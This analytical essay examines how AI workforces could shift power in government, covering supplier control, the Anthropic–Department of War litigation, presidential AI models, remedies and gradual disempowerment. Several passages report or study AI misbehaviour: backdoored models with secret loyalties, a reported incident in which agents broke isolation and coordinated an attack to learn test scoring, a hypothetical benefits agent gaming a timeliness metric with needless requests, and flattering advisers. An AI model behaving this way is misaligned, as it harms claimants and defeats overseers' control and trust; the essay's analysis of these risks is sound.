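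Loosemore notes that appeals to Britain's Department for Work and Pensions have risen by more than 60% since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefit claims appeared. The tools may have contributed, but the timing is weak evidence of this because more people also claimed disability benefits after the pandemic, and more decisions lead to more appeals even if nobody uses AI. A better test would compare how the share of decisions that people appeal changed after the tools appeared, for benefits with and without them. It would also help to know how many appellants had used one. We can't learn much from the rise about agents that can complete an application on their own, because it began well before they became common.

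The broader evidence has the same weakness. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Chan (2026) collected annual figures for 12 services from 2018 to 2025 and listed 84 potential cases of AI-driven surges in 11 jurisdictions. They think flooding is probably widespread already, mostly because language models make text so easy to produce, but they found no clear sign yet of more sophisticated use, such as agents navigating government websites on their own. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, the 84 are cases in which public bodies or credible observers attributed a surge to AI. Officials who attribute unusually fluent letters to AI may well be right, but the count measures what people believe, not how much AI changed demand.

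If agents do increase demand, the effect on power will depend on the service. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) distinguishes between requests that mainly benefit the person making them, requests that also benefit others, such as reporting a pothole, and contests in which one person's success is another's failure. An agent that helps a disabled man claim money he is legally entitled to weakens the government's hold over him. In a planning dispute, an agent may help either the developer or the neighbours win, but neither outcome takes power from the government.

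A sharp rise in requests could also push governments towards more central control. An office that receives five times as many appeals with the same staff has a strong reason to let AI answer them. Loosemore thinks governments will have to clarify their rules, and perhaps tighten them, which would remove grey areas that sometimes help people. He warns against adding new obstacles to keep the agents out, because he expects an arms race that both sides would lose. Requiring everyone to appeal in person would stop most agents, but also people who are too ill to travel.

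## Who controls the model: political leaders, agencies and suppliers

A central office can coordinate only the AI systems it controls. In an office staffed by people, the director gives the orders and everyone knows who she is. Control of an AI workforce, however, has several parts, and the law, the contract and the software may assign each part to a different party.

### Five control points

Someone can direct an AI workforce through the model's training, its standing instructions, the data it sees, the rules on who may use it, or the power to switch it off. The best public account of who holds each of these controls comes from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a lawsuit in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, which has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's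 Claude model for national security work. The last column of the table draws on the court's account of the facts.

| Control point | What its holder could do in the invented tax office | Who holds it for Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Make every AI auditor stricter, or make them all refuse political audits | Anthropic, though the department tests each new model before using it |
| Standing instructions | Have every audit treat a missing receipt as fraud | The department and its contractors. Anthropic cannot see their prompts. |
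| Data | Show the model which parties people give money to, or hide this from it | The department and its contractors |
| Access | Decide which officials may order an audit | The department, within a usage policy that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce |
| Off switch | Stop every audit at once | The department. Anthropic cannot shut down a model after delivery. |

Anthropic therefore had almost no control over the model after delivering it. A deployed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot update it the way a phone company updates a phone. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers then test. This evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, but the government produced nothing to contradict it.

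An agency that buys the ordinary commercial version of Claude gives the supplier more control. That version has safeguards that detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene, while the one in Claude Gov only records a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, the company's general policy limited what the agency could do with the system.

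### A president's preferences in every decision

A president who held all five points across the government would come close to what Rozenshtein calls the "unitary artificial executive". The phrase plays on unitary executive theory, which holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it.

Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could strengthen a president. One is the total enforcement of existing laws. AI could also make emergency powers permanent by making serious attacks a constant threat, and the United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in force. A president could use AI to flood public debate with messages tailored to each reader, because the First Amendment does not limit how much the government says. In national security, AI that nobody can explain would work inside secret programmes, which the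 legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box". These four mechanisms extend what a president can do, and the fifth gives him more control over how officials carry out his decisions.

The federal government has nearly 3 million employees, but even the most diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 issues. Rozenshtein imagines a model that learns the president's preferences from his speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would check every memo and recommendation against it. A rule on wetlands or organic labels would then reflect what the president would probably want, even if he had never thought about it. His staff would regularly show him a sample of decisions and correct the model where he disagreed.

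Rozenshtein cites the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, as an early example. In 2025 it used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them a way to resign. Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download Llama and run it. In a second exercise, employees listed what they had done that week. Rozenshtein told the law professor Jack Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that he did not know how far DOGE had got with feeding those emails to the model. The episode suggests that a White House would be willing to try this kind of monitoring, but it is poor evidence that the monitoring works.

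Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn what a president wants when the president may not know himself. He cited an American attack on a boat in September 2025, during a campaign of strikes near Venezuela. A commander ordered a second strike, and President Trump later said he would not have wanted it. Rozenshtein thought Trump would have approved the strike if he had expected no bad publicity. He conceded that AI would help least with such prominent decisions, and expected it to matter most for small ones, such as whether somebody qualifies for a benefit or owes an import duty. He estimated that decisions about individual cases make up about 99% of the executive branch's work by volume.

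A president could change the decisions of some AI-run services even if the model had very little information about him. Suppose a system scores 100,000 asylum applications from 0 to 100, and the government grants the 40,000 that score above 50. Raising the threshold to 70 might cut the number granted to 15,000. The president could do this without persuading any asylum officers, and his successor could lower the threshold to 30 on her first day. Courts might object to either change, but the officials who used to decide the cases could no longer slow it down.

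Reviewing a sample of decisions would give the president less control over the rest than it seems to. If he reviewed 20 a week, he would see about 1,000 a year, so a kind of decision that made up one in 10,000 would reach him about once a decade. The staff who picked the samples and retrained the model would decide most questions in his name, much as software designers once decided what Dutch student-grant law meant. Rozenshtein replies to such doubts that the model only has to follow the president's wishes better than the present bureaucracy does, and he thinks even 10% more control would matter a great deal.

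One of his own scenarios shows that AI can also make the executive branch more powerful while leaving the president with less control. A military AI system detects a foreign intrusion at 3:47 in the morning and disables the attacker's networks within about three minutes. The president has no part in the decision and hears about it over breakfast.

*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) responds that the greater change will come from information flowing up to the president. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, imagines one model inside the Oval Office, with separate agents for subjects such as defence and finance, each drawing on classified and unclassified data. President Kennedy, for example, could have consulted such a model during the Cuban missile crisis after hearing from his advisers. DiNapoli thinks future presidents will want this tool because company executives and presidents'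 own subordinates already use AI. Few rules would constrain it, since most restrictions on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president.

Better information does not by itself reduce the number of people whose agreement a president needs. With DiNapoli's model, a president could learn that the tax office was stalling, but would still need somebody to carry out the audits. Rozenshtein's model would direct the people or systems that do the work, and DiNapoli's would make it more effective by showing the White House where officials were ignoring those directions. DiNapoli also warns that a model which flatters its user could create an echo chamber around the president, who would then get worse advice despite being better equipped.

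### Dismissing officials and directing them

Controlling officials takes both legal authority and practical means. The US Supreme Court greatly extended the president's legal authority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed a president to remove the agency's five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

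On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 that he was entitled to do so. It held that officials who exercise executive power act for the president, so he must be able to remove them at will. It also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress create independent agencies. The court did not decide whether the same rule applies to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, or to courts that Congress set up outside the regular judiciary.

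Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling gives the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), she listed other agencies whose protections are now in doubt, including the regulators of nuclear power and financial markets and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs. The ruling did not remove those employees' own protection. But the law professor Gillian Metzger pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority used very broad language and mentioned no exception for the civil service, although other precedents still protect it.

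The power to dismiss officials does not guarantee that those who remain will obey. Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's prediction that General Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and find that nothing happened. Richard Nixon already had the power to dismiss the tax official who locked the list of opposition supporters in his safe. But he would still have needed a successor willing to order audits of the people on it, and auditors willing to carry them out.

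Suppose the law protects the director of the invented tax office from dismissal, and AI systems carry out the audits. She can defy the president more easily than a director who depends on 5,000 auditors, because she alone decides whom the systems pursue. AI has concentrated power in her rather than in the president. If a court then lets the president dismiss her, he can appoint somebody who will give the systems his instructions, and he has almost nobody else to persuade. The power to dismiss her would not give him this much control if people still did the audits, because he would have to rely on her staff.

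### What a supplier can refuse

A government that does not build its own models also needs a company to supply them. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War tested how far a supplier can resist the government.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the US defence department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. That autumn, the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human control.

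The department argued that no private company should decide how the armed forces fight. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the senior official who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told the department to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that military decisions belonged to the department, but objected that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

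On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

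Two courts reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in one of the laws. She noted that the threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

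The federal appeals court in Washington, which dealt with the other law, first declined to suspend the designation. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing wartime technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by 2–1. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department believed its contract allowed, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that they were legally irrelevant. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement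 of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could be used against any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence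 work, but the appeals ruling does not stop other agencies from using it.

The courts mostly considered different ways Anthropic could interfere with a military operation, so they may disagree less than they seem to. Lin found that the company could not interfere with a model already in use. The appeals court worried that Anthropic could design a future model to refuse requests. The department can test for such refusals before it installs the model, though it may miss those that occur only in unusual situations.

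Apart from how it trained Claude, Anthropic's only real way to refuse was not to sign the contract. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance in breach of it, the company would probably have found out only through a leak or a lawsuit. The written ban still had some value because it gave a government lawyer or a contractor's engineer something specific to cite when objecting.

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it accepted use for all lawful purposes but kept limits on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems around them and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it added a clause against deliberately using its systems to spy on Americans.

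On paper, this gives OpenAI more control after delivery than Anthropic had, because a company that runs safety systems around its model can block requests as they arrive. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. OpenAI published only extracts from the contract, so outsiders can't tell who would prevail if the company's filters blocked something the department considered lawful.

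Hegseth was partly right to object to supplier vetoes, because nobody elected the heads of these companies and a supplier that could halt pension payments to get its way would be dangerous. But a company that openly declines to sell has much less power than one that can stop a running service. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Anthropic's refusal could therefore do little to stop a use that a capable competitor would accept, and it led to a government-wide ban.

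### Depending on one supplier

Some agencies stopped using Claude almost immediately. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. On 2 March, after the ban, the health department was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Department of War gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Contractors had built it into some of the products and services they supplied, so blocking a website would not have been enough.

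The government also had reason to regret the break. On 4 March, just after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. A government is unlikely to use a model from a supplier it has just called a security risk unless the alternatives are worse.

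Switching suppliers could leave the tax office unable to do most of its audits. Suppose it runs 2 million audits a year on one company's model and needs six months to adapt and test a replacement. It would otherwise have completed 1 million audits in that time. If the office had kept its 5,000 auditors, they could do 100,000 of them, at 40 a year each, but if it had let them go, it could do none. The supplier can therefore demand a large price increase before the office has good reason to leave. A pension service would be in a worse position, because people cannot wait six months for money they live on.

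Suppliers can also become dependent on the government. Hegseth's order put far more at risk for Anthropic than a $200 million agreement, because it also threatened Anthropic's business with the many companies that do some work for the military. If this example persuades other suppliers not to ask for restrictions, the government does not need to punish each company that insists on them.

### Secret loyalties

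Everyone in the Anthropic dispute knew what the company's restrictions were, but a model could also have a *secret loyalty*. This is a hidden tendency, which somebody has trained into the model, to favour one party, such as the supplier, a political leader or a foreign government. A tax model with a secret loyalty to its maker could pass every ordinary test and still treat the maker's friends leniently. Rozenshtein's presidential model would also be biased, but officials who consulted it would know whose views it reflected.

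Experiments show that developers can hide behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models that behaved well until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams investigated a model with a concealed aim. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its training data or internal workings, did not. These results suggest that an examiner needs far more access than an ordinary customer gets, but they come from deliberate tests on a few models, so they cannot show how common secret loyalties are.

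The department that buys a model has the experts, the security clearances and a reason to check it for loyalty to the supplier. Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". But the department has no such reason to look for a bias towards the president who appointed its leaders, and it might even have introduced that bias itself, through its instructions or by retraining the model. After *Slaughter*, a president can probably also dismiss the head of any executive agency that reports an awkward result. The supplier is no better placed to investigate, because it would have to expose its own misconduct.

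### Remedies and what they cost

Most of the proposed remedies cover only some of the five control points.

| Remedy | Control points it helps to check | Cost in speed | Position in the United States in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs kept as public records | Instructions, data, access | Almost none while the service runs | Partial. The law on presidential records may cover some logs. |
| Auditors who answer to legislatures and courts | All five, if they have full access | Little for checks afterwards, possibly weeks for approval in advance | Partial. The GAO plans to hire AI experts. |
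| Several suppliers | Training, off switch | Slower upgrades, because each model needs its own tests | The Department of War buys from several, but demands the same terms from all. |
| AI capacity for the other branches | Instructions, data and access, through better oversight | None for the agency at first, then delays from more challenges | Partial. A 2025 agreement made Claude available to all three branches. |

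Logs are the cheapest safeguard. They would preserve instructions that a director had deleted, but would not reveal a loyalty secretly trained into the model. DiNapoli suggests that Congress refuse to fund a presidential model unless its prompts, outputs and logs are preserved. However, a president could claim that his exchanges with the model were confidential advice, and the public usually has to wait at least five years after he leaves office to request his records. The records may help historians, and perhaps prosecutors, but they would come too late for somebody facing an improper audit now.

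Auditors can act sooner if they are independent. Rozenshtein proposes an inspector general for AI, with technical staff and access to classified systems, but he worries that agencies could capture the office. A president could also dismiss its head, as Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. The GAO is safer from this because it works for Congress. Courts can appoint their own experts, but only after somebody has brought a case. Both the GAO and the courts depend on the executive to hand over classified material.

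How much auditors slow a service down depends on what they must approve. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 1,000 families a day. If auditors took two weeks to approve each new instruction, the system would wrongly refuse another 14,000 families before the agency could correct it. A better rule would let corrections take effect immediately and delay only changes that affect whom the government investigates or punishes, because a two-week wait would do little harm to most honest tax campaigns.

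Buying from several suppliers protects a service against a price increase or a sudden ban, but does much less to restrain the government. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract the department signs allow "any lawful use". If all suppliers accept, none of their terms will restrain the department. A rule preventing any single official from moving work between suppliers would give a supplier's refusal more weight, but it would also slow a justified switch.

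Congress and the courts could use AI to keep up with an executive that already has it. A legislative committee could search 2 million audit files for signs that targets were chosen for political reasons, and tribunals could sort a backlog of appeals. But the General Services Administration (GSA), part of the executive branch, negotiated the AI agreement that covered all three branches. On 27 February, the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for federal agencies. A legislature that wants to investigate the president would therefore do better to sign its own contracts with AI suppliers.

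Congress would also need its own experts, but in 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on such subjects. Rozenshtein wants to restore the office but doubts that knowledge would be enough, since both parties like presidential power when they hold it. He also suggests that agencies should need permission from Congress before they deploy highly capable AI. That would take more time than any of the other remedies, and he expects presidents to veto limits on their own power.

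Governments will ask for exemptions from all these rules in an emergency, sometimes with good reason. If AI makes emergencies permanent, the exemptions could become permanent too. Rozenshtein suggests that emergency declarations should expire after 30 or 60 days unless somebody renews them. Even then, a president could have a month or two to direct an AI workforce without these checks. At 2 million audits a year, the invented tax office could complete more than 160,000 in the first 30 days.

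## Whether the AI systems themselves could come to hold the power

A president who directed an AI workforce without these checks would still rely on it to tell him what it had done. If its reports were one-sided, the AI could in effect make most of his decisions, even if he signed every order.

AI systems could come to hold power in three ways. They might advise leaders so thoroughly that the leaders only choose what the systems recommend. AI agents in different offices might begin to act together, although nobody told them to. Or institutions might stop needing people and slowly stop serving them, without any AI system trying to take control.

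Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems are already centres of power, a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and companies. They base this on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans, and do not claim that the systems are conscious or persons. But a bank can replace its loan model if the model turns away customers the bank wants, so the model has no power of its own unless it can resist being replaced.

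The director of the invented tax office could test this by ordering her AI systems to halve the audits of small shops. If the audits fell and stayed down, she would be in charge. If they crept back up within a few months, something would be counteracting her order, though it might be her own staff or an old revenue target she had forgotten to change.

### Leaders who see only what their advisers show them

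*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI advisers with the ministers of imperial China. An emperor had the final say on everything but could not read every report from so large a country, so power tended to move to whoever handled the documents. Niu describes three versions of this shift.

In 207 BC, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao brought the emperor a deer and called it a horse. When the emperor asked his officials, some said it was a horse to please Zhao. Zhao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted, and after that the officials were too frightened to contradict him. Niu sees a parallel in AI training that rewards answers people like, because it can teach models to agree with users who are wrong.

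After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors sent urgent military orders through palace eunuchs because the regular civil service was slow. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could sometimes influence his decisions without forging anything, because news of a famine made no difference if it arrived after he had approved a campaign. Niu compares them to the search step in many AI systems, which picks the few documents that the model reads.

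The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for himself. That left the emperor with far too much to read, and secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. Rejecting a draft meant working out his own answer, while approving it took a stroke of red ink. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed. A tax auditor with 18 AI-written assessments to sign each day would be under much the same pressure to approve them.

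A ruler can evidently keep every formal power and still lose control of the results. These cases are weaker evidence about AI, because each intermediary was a person or faction with something to gain. Zhao Gao, for example, went on to force the emperor to kill himself. A search tool that ranks complaints too low has no such motive, and unless somebody designed it that way for their own benefit, it may just leave a minister badly informed. A flattering model also differs from Zhao, who made officials agree with him. The model agrees with the ruler, so it would entrench the ruler's existing opinions more than replace them.

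Chinese emperors also found a way around their secretaries. From the late seventeenth century, the Qing emperors received sealed reports that bypassed the usual offices, written by officials they had chosen. The tax director could similarly read some complaints herself. Suppose her office receives 400 complaints a week, which an AI system condenses into one page, and 5% of them describe a fault that the page leaves out. If she reads 20 of the letters at random each week, she has a 64% chance of reading about the fault in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks.

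Niu proposes that AI systems record which documents they found but excluded, with a reason for each, and that every important recommendation come with a written case against it. The second idea has worked in courtrooms for centuries. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented, which Niu treats as an example of how readily people accept a fluent draft. The opposing lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined him, but a minister reading a briefing has no opposing lawyer to check it.

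Niu also tests part of the theory with data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administrations absorb their failures quietly, fewer failures should become public. Niu compared the United Nations' score for each country's online public services with the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the chance that the database recorded any incident there the next year fell by about ten percentage points.

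That result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second method met the threshold but could use only six of the countries. The UN publishes its score every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain less information than their number suggests. The database also includes failures by private companies, which have little to do with a government's website. Niu acknowledges that the figures cannot show whether a country has fewer failures or hides them. Even a much stronger result would be evidence only of how visible failures are, not of who holds the power.

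Niu's use of Robodebt is less convincing. Niu argues that the automated system shielded the Australian Cabinet from the effects of its own policy, but officials, not the software, left income averaging out of the proposal that ministers approved.

### Many services or one agent

An AI adviser would need only one leader's trust to gain power, but AI agents spread across a government would need a common aim and a way to pursue it together. There is a well-known argument that they would not necessarily have either.

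Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, looked at how developers produce AI systems and what the systems do, which is mostly to perform tasks for somebody. He objected to imagining advanced AI as a single mind with goals, and argued that even AI that surpassed people at everything could consist of many separate services. Sotala (2020) defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time. A translation service might need detailed knowledge of history and engineering, but it would still hand over the translation and stop. Developers could also build agents with longer-term goals, but Drexler regarded these as one product among others, not a requirement for progress in AI.

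A government could therefore have excellent passport and benefits services that are not connected to each other. The argument is strongest under four conditions, which AI agents in 2026 only partly meet.

| Condition | How it keeps services apart | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | A service that only renews licences has little use for an ally. | Largely met in public services, though Ajman's licence agent already works across two departments |
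| Limited memory | A service that forgets each case cannot carry out a long plan. | Weaker. Agents that work for hours or days have to keep notes. |
| Varied models | Different models are less likely to reach the same idea or trust each other's messages. | Depends on purchasing. A shared platform makes it easy for many offices to choose the same model. |
| No shared channel | Services that cannot communicate cannot divide up work. | Weakening by design. The Emirati government is connecting all its federal services to one assistant. |

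In *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler looks back on the report and concludes that its model fits today's AI quite well, although language models turned out very different from anything he expected. One difference, which affects the first condition, is that the same language model can assess a tax return, write a letter or plan a project. A narrow public service is therefore usually a general system assigned a narrow task. Its instructions and permissions limit it to that task, and an official can widen them in an afternoon.

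The best evidence on the last condition comes from a test of hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test would score them. The investigators warned that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and that these agents were often unreliable.

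So agents can organise themselves on a large scale without being told to, and a developer can be wrong about whether its agents are isolated. A government that relied on its services being separate would have to keep testing whether they were.

The incident is much weaker evidence of what agents in a benefits office would try to do. OpenAI had set its agents to attack software, and many of those that looked for a way to cheat had a task that was impossible to complete honestly. They were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to govern anyone. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never joined the exchange. A benefits agent gets cases that it can finish without breaking into anything. No public service is known to have had a similar incident.

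AI agents that decide benefits claims could still share a reason to cheat if their managers used a poor measure of their performance. Suppose a ministry scores its agents by how many claims they decide within ten days, and the clock stops whenever an agent asks for another document. One agent finds that a needless request on the ninth day protects its score, and mentions this in a case note that other agents read. If the ministry handles 100,000 claims a month and the trick spreads to a fifth of them, 20,000 families a month wait longer for their money.

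The agents in this example would have done harm, but they would not yet hold power, because the ministry could stop them by changing the score. They would begin to hold power if they found another way to delay claims after the change, or hid their actions from managers who looked. An inspector could not rely on finding messages between the agents, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and thousands of them might discover the same trick separately.

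### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that requires no plotting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work and so cannot neglect people for long. They think this dependence matters more than it appears to, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

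States depend on their citizens in three ways. They need citizens' taxes, which is also where the intelligence curse argument starts. They need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders and whose families a government has to treat tolerably well. They also need people to write, interpret and apply the law. If AI did most of this legal work, laws might become so complicated that nobody could understand them without asking an AI system.

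The change might look like success for a long time. Crime and petty corruption could fall while public services improved. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, because people would have less influence even if they lived well. In *absolute disempowerment*, the state would treat people as a nuisance or a threat, and they might struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

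People would presumably object, but Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why objecting might fail. First, a country that kept people in charge could fall behind rivals that did not. Second, repairing one institution can put more strain on another. For example, if AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay every citizen an income. Citizens would then have to trust the state more because they relied on it for their living, while losing influence over it because it no longer depended on their work.

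This argument is theoretical. Its closest precedent is the oil states, where the evidence supports it for autocracies but much less for democracies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers cannot yet measure the problem well. They suggest tracking, among other things, how complex laws become and how much elections and other democratic procedures still affect what governments do. An AI-run benefits office would be a good place to start, because anyone could check how soon its decisions changed after an election or a court ruling.

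### Who would be left in charge

Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, makes the most direct case against this argument in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He accepts that governments might neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but he sees no reason for the few dozen people at the top of the leading states and AI companies to let themselves lose power. If their AI systems were honest, they would warn them. Davidson therefore expects that either a small group of people will end up with the power, or AI systems will take it because they are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend.

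He guesses that a world where developers solve the technical problem of alignment but everybody still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough, so the figure is more an opinion than a calculation. He also thinks people would have time to respond to a gradual change, and that handing decisions to AI could be good if it served people better than officials do.

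In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the *Gradual Disempowerment* researchers replies that loyal AI systems might not be enough. Suppose several small states are in an arms race, and each has an AI diplomat that represents it faithfully. The diplomats might negotiate a truce, or they might compete to make threats they can't take back. The researcher is unsure which is more likely, and says it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

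People at the top can also lose power to the institutions they lead. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king does not decide what anybody pays. Ministers could perhaps become similar figureheads, signing documents while AI systems serve the ministry's routines and targets. But British kings noticed that they were losing power. One was executed in 1649 and another fled in 1688 before Parliament's position was secure, so their history is little like a gradual loss of power that nobody notices.

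Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society sliding towards disaster with almost no opposition. He expects strikes, political movements and conflict, possibly long before AI is capable of what people fear, because people act on what they believe is coming. For example, customers who wrongly believe their bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička offers his historical examples as illustrations, so they do not show that resistance would succeed.

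The benefit scandals give each side some support. In both the Netherlands and Australia, people outside the agency eventually forced it to stop, though Dutch parents waited more than a decade for judges, journalists and members of parliament to help them. Stopping an agency this way would be much harder if AI systems controlled by the same government had also taken over the courts and the news.

For a single AI-run service, Davidson's prediction that a few people would hold power is more plausible, because somebody still writes the instructions and can see whether the service follows them. Everyone would lose power only if many institutions changed in the same way at about the same time and nobody could change them back.

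### Whether a government could go back

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people might lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, until they no longer have the skills to take charge again. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process in which institutions delegate more because officials look slow beside AI, the officials then lose their skills, and eventually nobody can challenge the system. The earlier steps are plausible, since people do forget what they stop practising, but the last step is doubtful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

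Governments have had to scale back older kinds of automation. In 2006 Indiana gave a group of companies led by IBM a ten-year contract, worth more than a billion dollars, to process applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits through call centres and online forms. About 1,500 state employees moved to one of the contractors. Applicants complained of lost documents and wrongful refusals, and in 2009 the governor cancelled the contract. The state then put caseworkers back in local offices, where applicants could meet them. It could do this fairly quickly because many people who knew the work were still doing some version of it.

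Canada found it much harder. Before launching a new payroll system, Phoenix, in 2016, the federal government cut about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs and replaced them with some 550 staff in one town. Phoenix underpaid, overpaid or failed to pay tens of thousands of public servants, and within about 18 months the outstanding errors totalled more than half a billion Canadian dollars. The government opened extra pay offices and hired hundreds of people, including former advisers. It did not go back to the old system and was still using Phoenix years later.

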